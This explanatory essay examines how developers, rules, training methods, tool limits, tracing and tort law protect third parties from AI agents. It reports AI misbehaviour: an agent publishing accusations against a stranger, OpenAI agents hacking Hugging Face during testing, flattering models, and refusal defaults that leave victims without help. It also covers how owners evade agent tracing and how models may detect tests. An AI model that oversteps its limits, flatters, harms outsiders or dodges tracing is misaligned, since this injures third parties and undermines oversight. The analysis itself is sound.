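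The flight example addresses the problem that Köbis and colleagues found in their die-roll experiments, where people got dishonest results by setting a vague goal. It doesn't address explicit requests to lie. If the user had written "tell them my mother died", he would have been asking for a lie to get money, which the root rule on breaking the law probably covers. A negotiating agent's bluff about its limit price is much harder to classify, because it is usually lawful. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, a complaint that could also apply to the flight example.

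Other examples restrict what an assistant can pass on from memory. In one described by Clubic, a user who has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy later asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the message should mention only dietary restrictions. In another, the user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking, and ChatGPT plans a birthday outing of ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety in the invitation. Leo never agreed to have ChatGPT remember information about him, so this rule directly protects a third party. It would also protect the sister whose diagnosis might end up in a note to a work colleague.

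The change that matters most for agents concerns side effects, which are consequences of an action beyond the task itself. The rules on side effects include a duty to limit disruption to people who are not users. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals. According to thezvi, it was previously a root rule, and he calls the change a demotion. He also reports an assessment from Claude Opus, which he apparently consulted, that little would change in practice, given what users could already do.

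A user can explicitly waive a user-level principle. This makes sense if the side effect is a mess in his own files, since he has to live with it. It makes much less sense if the side effect is 300 emails to strangers, because he would be waiving their protection. OpenAI could split the principle, keeping effects on the user at the user level and moving effects on everyone else to a level he cannot override.

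One related rule that remained at root requires the model to treat side effects as real unless it is explicitly told otherwise, even when a task appears to be a simulation or a test. This can help protect outsiders. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

### Other ways to divide the rules

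Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules. The outermost tier contains immutable restrictions that apply to everyone, such as those on illegal content. In the middle tier, a company chooses optional restrictions and requirements for its own product, such as a ban on swearing. In the innermost tier, users set their own requirements within the limits of the other two.

The tiers separate what the law forbids from what the company has decided to forbid, while OpenAI's root level combines them. Someone who objects to a restriction therefore knows whether to complain to a legislator or to the company. The tiers do not settle which tier each restriction belongs in. The office bot that mocks a colleague may be lawful in many places, so any restriction on it would fall under the company's tier, and one company might permit the bot while another refused.

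Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October update widened the gap. Under the constitution, Claude should act on the instructions of its principals but still care about other people. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution's standards for a good professional also include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

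That addresses third parties more clearly than a rule about side effects does, and it fits the evidence on bargaining well, since it allows an agent to bargain hard but not to lie. But the constitution reserves its hard constraints for extreme cases, such as weapons capable of mass casualties. For most harm to individuals, it calls for weighing the harm against the benefits, considering how severe and reversible the harm is and whether the person at risk consented. A woman who is falsely accused might reasonably want a firmer rule.

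The agent framework OpenClaw is much more permissive because it leaves nearly everything to the owner. Its default persona file tells the agent to be careful with emails and anything public, and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. These are good rules for protecting strangers, but both the owner and the agent can edit the file. A single vague rule in the persona file did not protect Scott Shambaugh. The only dependable limits are the owner's tool policy and whatever the developer has trained into the model.

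### Refusing to harm and stepping in to protect

Developers generally ask assistants to avoid taking part in harm, but restrict them from intervening to stop it. An assistant avoids taking part when it declines to write a false accusation. If it also emails the intended victim to warn her, or reports its user to the police, it intervenes in a situation that it knows only from one side. The 2025 Model Spec ruled out acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, and gave whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. Anthropic's constitution gives Claude a special responsibility for not causing harm itself, and distinguishes this from intervening in harms it was not asked about, which its role should limit.

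One reason for the difference is that wrongly refusing a request does much less harm than wrongly reporting someone to the police. Suppose a million users describe a conflict with someone, and 100 of them are planning violence. A model flags 90 of the 100, but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which is 9,999 people. Fewer than one in 100 of the users it flags are planning violence. If the model refuses to draft a message for anyone it flags, almost 10,000 innocent users have to write their own, whereas if it contacts the police, it reports those same users for planning a crime.

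A false report can also create a new victim. For example, a man who has convinced his assistant that his former girlfriend is dangerous could get it to report her, and so harass her through official channels.

Under this restriction, the model also does not report the 90 people it was right about. A company can take some of the steps that a model should not. Human reviewers could look at all 10,089 flagged accounts before anyone acted, although this would take about 1,680 hours at ten minutes each. They could also use evidence from outside the conversation, such as the report that Jane Doe sent to OpenAI about her alleged stalker. The argument against vigilant software therefore does not excuse a company that ignores a victim's complaint.

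A milder intervention is for the assistant to speak only to its own user. thezvi quotes a passage from the new Spec about someone who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the possible regret and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what he might decide as a decision he has already made. Pausing to reflect protects the recipient a little without taking anything away from the user.

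### How a rule gets into a shared model

A developer has to train a model to follow a written rule. In the most common approach, the developer collects requests where the rule matters, has the model produce several replies to each, and has people or another model judge which reply is best. The developer then trains a reward model to predict those judgements as a score, and adjusts the original model's weights so that replies with high predicted scores become more likely.

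A limit trained into a model's weights reaches every user, whatever persona they add. But training only makes the model likely to keep to the limit, and a persona unlike any in the training examples may bring out behaviour that the developer did not expect. OpenAI also trains its models to rank instructions by authority, and this learned behaviour can fail too.

More recent methods give the model the rule itself. In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. CNA reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models internalize the principles in the updated Spec. A model that has learned the reasons for a rule may apply it better in a situation that nobody wrote an example for, such as when a volunteer has just rejected an agent's code.

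### Penalties and constraints

The developer must also decide how harm to third parties should count in training. Let *r* be a reply's reward, which measures how well it serves the user, and let *c* be the harm it does to third parties. The developer can apply a penalty by maximizing *r* − λ*c*, where λ (lambda) sets how heavily each unit of harm counts. Another option is a constraint, which means maximizing *r* while requiring *c* to stay at or below a threshold τ (tau).

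Suppose a user wants a letter demanding money from a former business partner. Reply A is bland, Reply B is blunt and accurate, and Reply C adds an invented accusation of theft and a promise to tell the partner's employer.

| Reply | *r* | *c* | *r* − λ*c* with λ = 0.5 | Allowed with τ = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, bland | 5 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| B, blunt and accurate | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | Yes |
| C, invented accusation | 12 | 6 | 9 | No |

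With λ = 0.5, the penalty selects C because its high reward outweighs its cost. The constraint excludes C and selects B, the better of the two remaining replies.

A larger λ would fix this example, since any value between 1 and 2 selects B. But suppose the user stands to gain much more from frightening his partner, so that C's reward is 30. With λ = 4, the scores are 5 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C, so the penalty still selects C. With λ = 5, the scores are 5, 2 and 0, so it selects A.

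No value of λ now selects B, because B beats A only if λ is below 2 and beats C only if λ is above 4.6. A developer who relies on a penalty has to choose between a model that defames people when the stakes are high and one that writes bland letters for everyone. The constraint still selects B whatever C's reward is, which expresses mathematically the claim that no amount of user preference can outweigh certain wrongs.

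*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the constraint into the training of language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training on human judgements described above. Dai and colleagues had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. During training, λ rose when the average cost was above the limit and fell when it was below. The costs covered harm in general and did not single out third parties.

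A limit on average cost can still allow some defamatory replies. Suppose a developer keeps the original rewards and requires only that the average cost stay at or below 2. A model that writes B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time has an average cost of exactly 2 and an average reward of 8, compared with 7 for always writing B. One letter in five would then contain the invented accusation. An average limit is suitable for nuisances, such as the length of honest but unwelcome emails, but for defamation the limit has to apply to each reply.

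Constraints also have weaknesses. If the cost model scores the invented accusation at 1.5 because it has no information showing that the theft never happened, C meets the threshold and is easily the top choice. A limit on each reply also doesn't restrict volume, so 500 emails scored at 1 each would all be allowed.

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained a model to follow a safety configuration, a plain-language description of what is allowed in a particular setting. An authorized person can adjust the limit by changing the description, without retraining the model, so a game studio could permit violent scenes that a school would not. This is a good way to handle Kirk's middle tier. But the people a reply describes have no say in the configuration, so a developer would still need some rules that no configuration can relax.

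### Checks outside the model

Training makes a model likely to keep to the limit but doesn't guarantee it, so developers add checks that work even if the model misbehaves. One such check is a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or replies and blocks those it recognizes as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested a pair of classifiers on 10,000 artificial attempts to extract dangerous information. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

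Those classifiers mainly detected help with weapons, where the text is dangerous whoever reads it. Harassment is harder to detect from the text alone. "He stole from the firm" is defamatory if false and useful to others if true, and a classifier can't tell which from the words. Classifiers could still detect threats, home addresses and diagnoses of private individuals fairly reliably, because those are visible in the text.

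Permission gates limit what an agent can do, regardless of what it writes. Clubic describes an example from the new Spec in which ChatGPT must book a business trip to London. It must first propose a clear mandate, with a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and must not exceed these limits even if doing so would serve the user. In another, the user has authorized it to pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking, but it must still stop if the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, a common sign of fraud.

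In these examples, the model enforces the limits on itself. A payment card with a $4,000 limit would enforce the same budget even if the model ignored its instructions. Similarly, an email tool that can send only to people in the user's address book is a stronger safeguard than an instruction not to contact strangers. To protect third parties, developers should build limits into the tools wherever a program can check the condition, and rely on the model where judgement is needed, such as in deciding whether an accusation is fair.

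Human approval before publication suits those cases. It works best if the approval screen shows the owner what a stranger would object to, such as the name of anyone the text describes and the claims about them. A prompt like "This article says that Scott Shambaugh acted out of insecurity. Publish it?" makes the owner consider that specific claim, while "Publish this article?" is easy to approve without checking.

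Requiring the owner's approval protects well against accidents but poorly against malice, because a stalker would approve everything. It also may not have stopped the owner of the agent MJ Rathbun, who had told it not to ask. But once an owner has approved a specific accusation, he can no longer say that the agent acted alone.

### Where enforcement fails

Some harm is invisible in any single conversation. A user might ask for one stern message to his former wife in each of 40 separate chats. Each request looks reasonable, and the model would have to connect them to recognize a campaign. Even a single long chat can hide the pattern, because OpenAI notes that ChatGPT cuts conversations that are too long to process and prioritizes the newest and most relevant parts. The company can see the whole account, so it can count messages about the same person more easily than the model can. But this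 requires monitoring private chats, which intrudes on the privacy of the many users who have done nothing wrong.

A model can also fail by refusing requests it should help with. When two root-level principles conflict, the 2025 Spec says the model should default to inaction. This is usually the safe choice for an agent about to delete files, but it is less safe for a woman who needs help writing a police statement that includes her stalker's name, address and habits. If the model treated her statement as an exposure of private information and refused to help, it would protect the stalker at her expense.

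A user can also divide the work between several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's owner did. According to thezvi, OpenAI's new Spec bars its models from getting around restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly. That rule covers an agent that hands a forbidden task to another agent, but not an owner who divides the work between models.

Limits also vary between products of the same company. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI notice of 29 October, the day of the new Spec, about an update that reduces overly flattering language in ChatGPT. The update applied to the Free and Go plans and to signed-out users, but did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. The man in Doe's lawsuit was a paying subscriber, so a similar update would not have reached him if he was on Plus or Pro. According to another notice, OpenAI withdrew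 GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October but left it available through the API. An agent's owner can therefore keep using an older model after ordinary users have moved to one with newer training.

Developers have the most difficulty enforcing limits on open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded a model can remove the outer classifier, because it runs as a separate program. They can also weaken the trained limits by fine-tuning, as Padhi, Lu and colleagues did with a small Llama model. The developer cannot withdraw the copies or suspend the user's account. Any remaining limit must come from the services that carry the output, such as GitHub or a mail provider.

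Limits on hosted models can still prevent harm. Doe's former boyfriend allegedly used a popular product more or less as the company supplied it, and many people who would send a cruel message if it took one click would not install and retrain a model to do it. A developer's limit will not stop a determined programmer, so it should be judged by how much harm it prevents from people who would not go to that trouble.

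### How often models follow the rules

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. The best-known failure is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. *SpecEval* notes that this update broke OpenAI's own rules.

*SpecEval* tested compliance more systematically. Its software splits a developer's published rules into separate statements, generates requests that test each one, and has a model judge whether the replies comply. The study covered 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20% between providers. Each developer's own models judged compliance with its rules. This is a modest standard, since a company's model should at least satisfy that company's other models, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

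In February 2025, OpenAI released a set of prompts for testing adherence to its Model Spec alongside *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and it has since produced a broader suite called Model Spec Evals. An overall score can hide failures that affect third parties. Suppose a suite has 600 prompts, of which 20 concern people outside the conversation. A model could fail all 20 and still score almost 97%. The results would be useful here only if they listed those 20 separately, preferably both with and without a combative persona.

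A high score may also be less reassuring for an agent than for a chatbot. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of its messages, a user who reads each draft will probably catch the bad ones. An agent that sends 300 messages without review will send three bad ones on average, and if the errors are independent, it has a 95% chance of sending at least one.

GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* describes several other gaps in the evidence. Evaluations can miss patterns that occur in real use, such as extremely long chats, and it can be unclear whether a particular rule is tested at all. Models are also getting better at recognizing their situation, which could make it harder to draw out the behaviour a test is meant to detect. Some violations are hard to notice even after they happen, such as when a user does not realize that a model has manipulated him.

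Third parties are worse off than that user, who can at least reread the conversation, because they usually never see it. Monitoring after release, which GovAI suggests as a partial remedy, would therefore miss much of the harm to them if it relied on complaints from users. A developer could instead give recipients a way to report a message, and publish how often those reports involved a broken rule. Model judges can check a reply against a rule but can't report what it was like to receive it, so the developer could also pay volunteers to receive letters written under different personas and ask them which ones they found threatening or false.

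## Tracing the agent and compensating the injured

A reporting tool helps only people who know the message exists. Suppose an agent publishes a false claim that a bookkeeper stole from her employer. The bookkeeper has to find the claim, work out that an agent wrote it, identify the agent's owner, get the agent to stop, and obtain a correction or money. Even if each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about 17% of people in her position would complete all five.

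### Where the path breaks

The bookkeeper may never see the article and may notice only that clients have stopped calling. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) mentions a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger will discover at the airport that her seat is gone, but probably not that software cancelled it. Disclosure laws rarely require an agent's private owner to tell her.

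Finding the owner is harder still. The owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh came forward only anonymously. Companies have the same difficulty. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026). The two companies made the connection only when their separate investigations met.

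The owner can shut the agent down, the company that runs the model can suspend his account, and the website can delete the article. If only the website acts, the agent can publish the same claim elsewhere.

Redress then depends on evidence that other people hold. Jane Doe knew who was allegedly stalking her, but she had to ask a court for his chat logs. According to Futurism's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*, her filing called them "basic information she needs to protect herself".

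Shi and DiFranzo looked for routes that people like her could use. They examined 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Thirty of the documents clearly showed effects on third parties. Documents that acknowledged such effects rarely included a way to give the people affected notice, standing to complain or a reference number for the action. Thirty-seven documents clearly described how to record what an agent does, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action and have someone review it, and that one concerned the design of AI systems in general, not a working agent.

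These counts do not show how common complaint routes are. One person coded the documents, the researchers chose them for their technical detail, and another 28 documents partly described a route. A company may also handle complaints well without mentioning it in a research paper. But outsiders can use only a route they can find, so poor public documentation is an obstacle.

### Tracing an agent by what it reads

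Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find the account behind an agent. The injured person sees what the agent does. The vendor (the company whose computers run the model) logs each request under a customer's account but cannot see where the resulting text ends up. The method links the agent's actions to an account by planting something distinctive where the agent will read it and then searching the vendor's logs for it.

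The agent that attacked Shambaugh would have been a good candidate for this kind of tracing because it regularly checked for mentions and responses. An investigator could have posted a comment containing an invented reference code under the closed pull request. When the agent read the comment, the code would have entered the model's input and the vendor's log. The investigator would then have asked each vendor to search its logs for the code in a narrow window around that time. Although the owner habitually switched vendors, the search would still have worked if all of them took part, because the code would have been in the log of whichever vendor's model read the comment.

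Codes work well when the agent's owner isn't trying to hide. The researchers recovered every code they planted in conversations, but codes planted in web pages were sometimes lost when software summarized the pages before the model read them. An owner who wants to hide can destroy the code by having another program rephrase everything first. In that case, the investigator plants a random combination of ordinary features, such as an angry tone, a topic and a habit of speech, then uses a classifier to find sessions that contain enough of them. The owner can't easily remove them all, because his agent needs much of that information to do its job.

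The researchers tested this with five planted features. They counted a session as a match if the classifier found at least three of the features in a conversation, or at least four in the other settings.

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found, owner rephrases everything | Found, owner rewrites every feature on the full list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
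| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting largely defeats the method in conversations when the vendor uses five features. With nine, the vendor still found 84.7% of rewritten conversations, and the rewriting doubled the messages' length and lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the conversations were synthetic and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones.

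Even a low error rate can produce many wrong matches. If 10,000 conversations fall within the search window, an error rate of 1.5% wrongly flags about 150 of them. Requiring six of the nine features to match lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 conversations, but finds the right conversation only 79% of the time. If the agent returns, the investigator can repeat the test. Assuming independent errors, an innocent account active both times would match twice about four times in a million, while the responsible account would match twice 62% of the time. Tracing therefore works better for sustained harassment than for a single article.

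The method cannot find an agent that runs its model on the owner's machine, or one that has finished its work and stopped reading. It also works only if the vendor is honest and keeps logs. Even then, it identifies only an account, which the owner may have opened under a false name. The bookkeeper could not use the method herself, because the vendor would accept requests only from an authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.

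### What an owner owes the people his agent deals with

Once the bookkeeper knows the name of the agent's owner, she has to show that the owner is legally responsible for what the agent did. Agency law has long addressed this question for people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Riedl and Desai apply that law to software that buys and sells online.

A principal has to honour the deals he authorizes. His authorization includes whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require, so someone who tells an assistant to send a document overnight has also authorized it to choose a sensible courier. He may also have to honour a deal he never authorized. If he gives someone the title and business card of a vice-president, a seller may rely on those signs and hold him to a large contract. This rule, called apparent authority, places the risk on the principal because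 he controls the signs.

Suppose a man lets an agent use his marketplace account and tells it not to sell his bicycle for less than $80, but the agent agrees to sell it for $65. The buyer cannot see his instruction, so she would have a good argument that his account signalled authority to sell and that he must accept the price.

Agency law also lets third parties sue the agent. An agent who conceals that he represents someone else is liable on the contract himself. One who exceeds his authority must compensate a third party who loses money because of it, since the law treats him as having guaranteed his authority. These protections fail with software, which has no money and cannot be a defendant. Riedl and Desai suggest that courts may turn to developers who hide the agent's existence or its principal, or who do not train the agent to disclose them. Card payments partly solve the problem,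 since a seller can require a card before shipping. A restaurant that takes bookings without a card has nobody to charge when a bot reserves tables for resale and no one turns up.

This law fits the bicycle case better than the case of the bookkeeper, who made no deal with anyone. Outside contract law, employers are often liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a white paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that courts could similarly attribute an AI system's conduct to its developer, deployer or user without treating the system as a person. Courts would consider how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether it invited reliance, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and where it was deployed. No court has adopted this test. It would also help more with deciding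 whether to treat the conduct as intentional than with dividing damages between an owner and several companies.

### The defence that the AI acted alone

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred the owner of an agent from arguing in court that the agent caused the harm autonomously. The rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, was enacted as AB 316 and applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still dispute that they caused the harm, argue that they could not have foreseen it, or point to the fault of others.

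AB 316 therefore doesn't make anyone automatically liable. In a California court, the owner of MJ Rathbun could not use the defense that the agent wrote the article on its own, but could argue that nobody would have expected it to. That argument weakens as similar incidents become more common. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* makes this point about hacking by agents. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards.

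### Whom the injured person can sue

The bookkeeper has three main kinds of claim. Defamation requires a false and damaging statement about her that reaches someone else. In the United States, it usually also requires that the defendant was at least careless about whether the statement was true. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Product liability requires a defective product, such as one with a dangerous design or inadequate warnings.

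If the agent's owner ordered the article, he is in much the same position as someone who hired a writer, and the defamation claim is straightforward. If he didn't, his best defence is that he never knew about the statement. The obvious reply is that he let an agent publish claims about strangers without checking any of them, which is also the basis of a negligence claim. His position gets worse if he reads the article and leaves it up. Product liability hardly applies to him unless he supplies the agent to others.

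He might also invoke Section 230, the American statute under which a provider or user of an online service does not count as the publisher of information someone else provided. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) quotes the statute's definition of a provider of information, which includes anyone even partly responsible for creating it. An owner who configured the agent and told it to blog probably meets that definition. Even if he is liable, he may not have the money to compensate the injured person.

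A defamation claim against the developers of OpenClaw, the agent software, is weak because they neither wrote nor published the article. A claim about design is more promising because they made software that can let an agent publish accusations without approval, and they invite the agent to rewrite its own character. They would reply that the owner chose the permissions and that they cannot watch or stop what he runs on his own machine. That is a good defense to a claim that they failed to monitor him, but they could have required approval by default without monitoring anyone.

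A product liability claim may fail anyway if the harm is not physical, such as a damaged reputation. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites an online gambling case in which a federal court held that New York law requires physical injury for product liability.

**The model developer.** Two decisions in 2026 support holding a company responsible for its model's words. In one, a Munich regional court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims that linked two publishers to scams. The court treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own statements because they made connections that appeared in none of their sources. It rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources.

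On 24 July, Delaware judge Meghan Adams allowed conservative activist Robby Starbuck to continue his defamation suit against Google, though the court has not found Google liable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) lists the alleged statements, including invented rape accusations and an invented criminal record. Google does not claim that the statements are true. Starbuck says that, according to Google's AI, it had shown false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. This figure is poor evidence because he accuses the same system of constant falsehood, but at this stage Delaware courts consider only whether the alleged facts are conceivable.

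In both cases, Google's product allegedly gave false statements to the public. The developer of the model behind MJ Rathbun, by contrast, supplied text to a customer's software, which then published it, so the developer could fairly argue that the customer was the publisher. The bookkeeper's best answer would be that the model invented the accusation, so the developer did much more than pass on somebody else's words.

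A negligence claim is strongest when the developer has received a specific warning, as Doe says OpenAI did. Without one, the developer can argue that it had no reason to expect the harm. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow has separately told the court that the right to free speech does not shield the company.

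Another pending case comes closer to deciding what developers owe people who never used their product. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, is suing OpenAI in California. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April a federal judge let a separate suit by the son's estate continue. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged harm to others and whether it encouraged self-harm are not necessarily the same question, and he decided neither.

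Product liability applies only if the chatbot is a product. Accounts of how the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, treated this question differ. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court determined that the chatbot was a product for claims about its design, while Mondaq says the question was still open when the case settled. The court allowed the design claims to proceed but never ruled on their merits. OpenAI still denies that ChatGPT is a product, most recently in an October filing described in Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

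**The hosting platform.** A website that only displays an owner's article is the best protected of the four, because Section 230 was written for such sites. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) contrasts a phone company, which carries whatever callers say, with a newspaper, which chooses its words and is responsible for them. A host is closer to the phone company until its own AI rewrites or summarizes the article. If hosts were liable for everything they left up, they would have reason to delete accurate criticism as soon as anyone objected. The best argument against protecting them is that a host can delete a false accusation within minutes of a complaint.

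Suppose a jury awards the bookkeeper $100,000 and puts 60% of the fault on the owner, 25% on the software maker and 15% on the model developer. If each pays only its own share and nobody can find the owner, she collects $40,000. Tracing the owner therefore affects how much she recovers even when she can sue the companies.

An injured person may recover nothing if everyone was careful. Suppose reasonable precautions reduce attacks by a group of agents from ten a year to two. Under negligence law, the two remaining victims have no claim. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would compensate both victims. It would also make owners pay for harm they could not sensibly have prevented, so it would work better if they carried insurance.

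### Remedies before and after the harm

| Measure | What the injured person gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registering owners in advance | A name | Malicious owners can lie or stay outside the system |
| Keeping logs | Evidence of who ordered what | Logs hold private material about users and the people they discuss |
| A complaint channel for non-users | A way to stop the agent without a lawyer | False complaints |
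| A duty to act after notice | A deadline, and a claim if the company misses it | Pressure to suppress accurate criticism |
| Reports to the police | Protection from violence | Mistaken reports, and little help with ordinary defamation |

A complaint channel would probably help the most people for the least money. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving the affected person a reference number for the action, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organization and a way to get a correction. That person would not need access to the owner's prompts or the rest of the log. Complaints also have to produce a result, which Doe says her message to OpenAI did not.

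The law could require the company, once notified of a complaint, to review it within a fixed time, explain its decision and preserve the relevant logs. It should not require automatic deletion, which would let businesses remove accurate reviews by complaining about them.

Companies may have their own reasons to act. Riedl and Desai write that eBay spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, including work against counterfeit goods that no law required, and that this helped it win a lawsuit by Tiffany. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* reports that the design defects alleged in the *Garcia* case included a lack of reporting mechanisms. A developer without a complaint channel may therefore give future plaintiffs an argument.

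An outside complaint also strengthens the case for involving the police. In the earlier example of a model that watches for violent plans, 90 of the users it flags are dangerous and 9,999 are not. Suppose the dangerous users are 100 times as likely as the harmless ones to draw a complaint from someone they have threatened. After such a complaint, the chance that the flagged user is dangerous rises from under 1% to about 47%. That justifies urgent human review and, if the threats look credible, a report to the police.

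### The cost to anonymity and privacy

Registration would affect every owner, including a survivor of abuse who runs an agent under a pseudonym or an employee who publishes evidence against his company. If 100 of a million owners harass people, a register would have to collect all million names to identify them, and the harassers would have the most reason to give false names. Registration would make more sense for agents that handle other people's money, since a customer needs to know whom to sue.

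Tracing requires no registration, and the vendor runs the search internally. A hundred searches of 10,000 conversations each would scan up to a million conversations, but at the stricter error rate, only about 2,000 innocent matches would reach a human reviewer. Vendors would have to keep the logs, though, and detailed logs expose workers, customers and anyone else users discuss. Shi and DiFranzo favour keeping logs for a limited time, and for longer once a dispute begins. Deleting all logs after a day would protect privacy well, but they would be gone by the time most victims complained.

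People could also abuse tracing. A company might use it to unmask a critic, and a stalker might claim that his victim's agent was harassing him. Chocron and colleagues would require authenticated, auditable requests and review before action, but their list of possible requesters includes platform abuse teams and infrastructure providers. A request from one of these should not be enough to reveal a name.

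A vendor could stop an agent without revealing its owner. It could forward the complaint to the owner, pause the agent if the owner did not answer, and withhold the owner's name unless a court ordered its release. This procedure could have stopped the agent that attacked Shambaugh without identifying anyone. The bookkeeper would still need a name to seek damages.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

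An owner who orders an agent to attack someone could avoid the harm simply by not giving the order. Liability will deter him only if he expects someone to find him. If the harm is valued at $20,000, his expected liability is $1,000 with a 5% chance of being caught and $12,000 with a 60% chance. Some people will attack regardless, especially if they are obsessed with the victim. The model developer can then most easily prevent the harm, since it can refuse to write a plain threat and suspend an account after a credible complaint, even though it can't tell whether an accusation is true.

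When an agent attacks someone without its owner's instruction, the cost of each precaution the owner could have taken should be compared with the harm it would prevent. Suppose an agent publishes five posts a day and its owner values his time at $30 an hour. Spending 30 seconds approving each post would cost him about $456 a year. If only one post in ten names a person, approving just those would cost about $46. Suppose that without approval there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that does $20,000 of harm, an expected loss of $200 a year. Approving every post would cost more than it saves, but approving only the posts that name people would be well worth it.

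The software maker should be responsible for including that approval step and turning it on by default, because it can build the step once for all its customers, while each owner would otherwise have to think of it and set it up himself. The owner is better placed to read the posts, because he knows what the agent is for and can check a claim before it appears. If he turns approval off, he should bear most of the responsibility for what the agent publishes after that.
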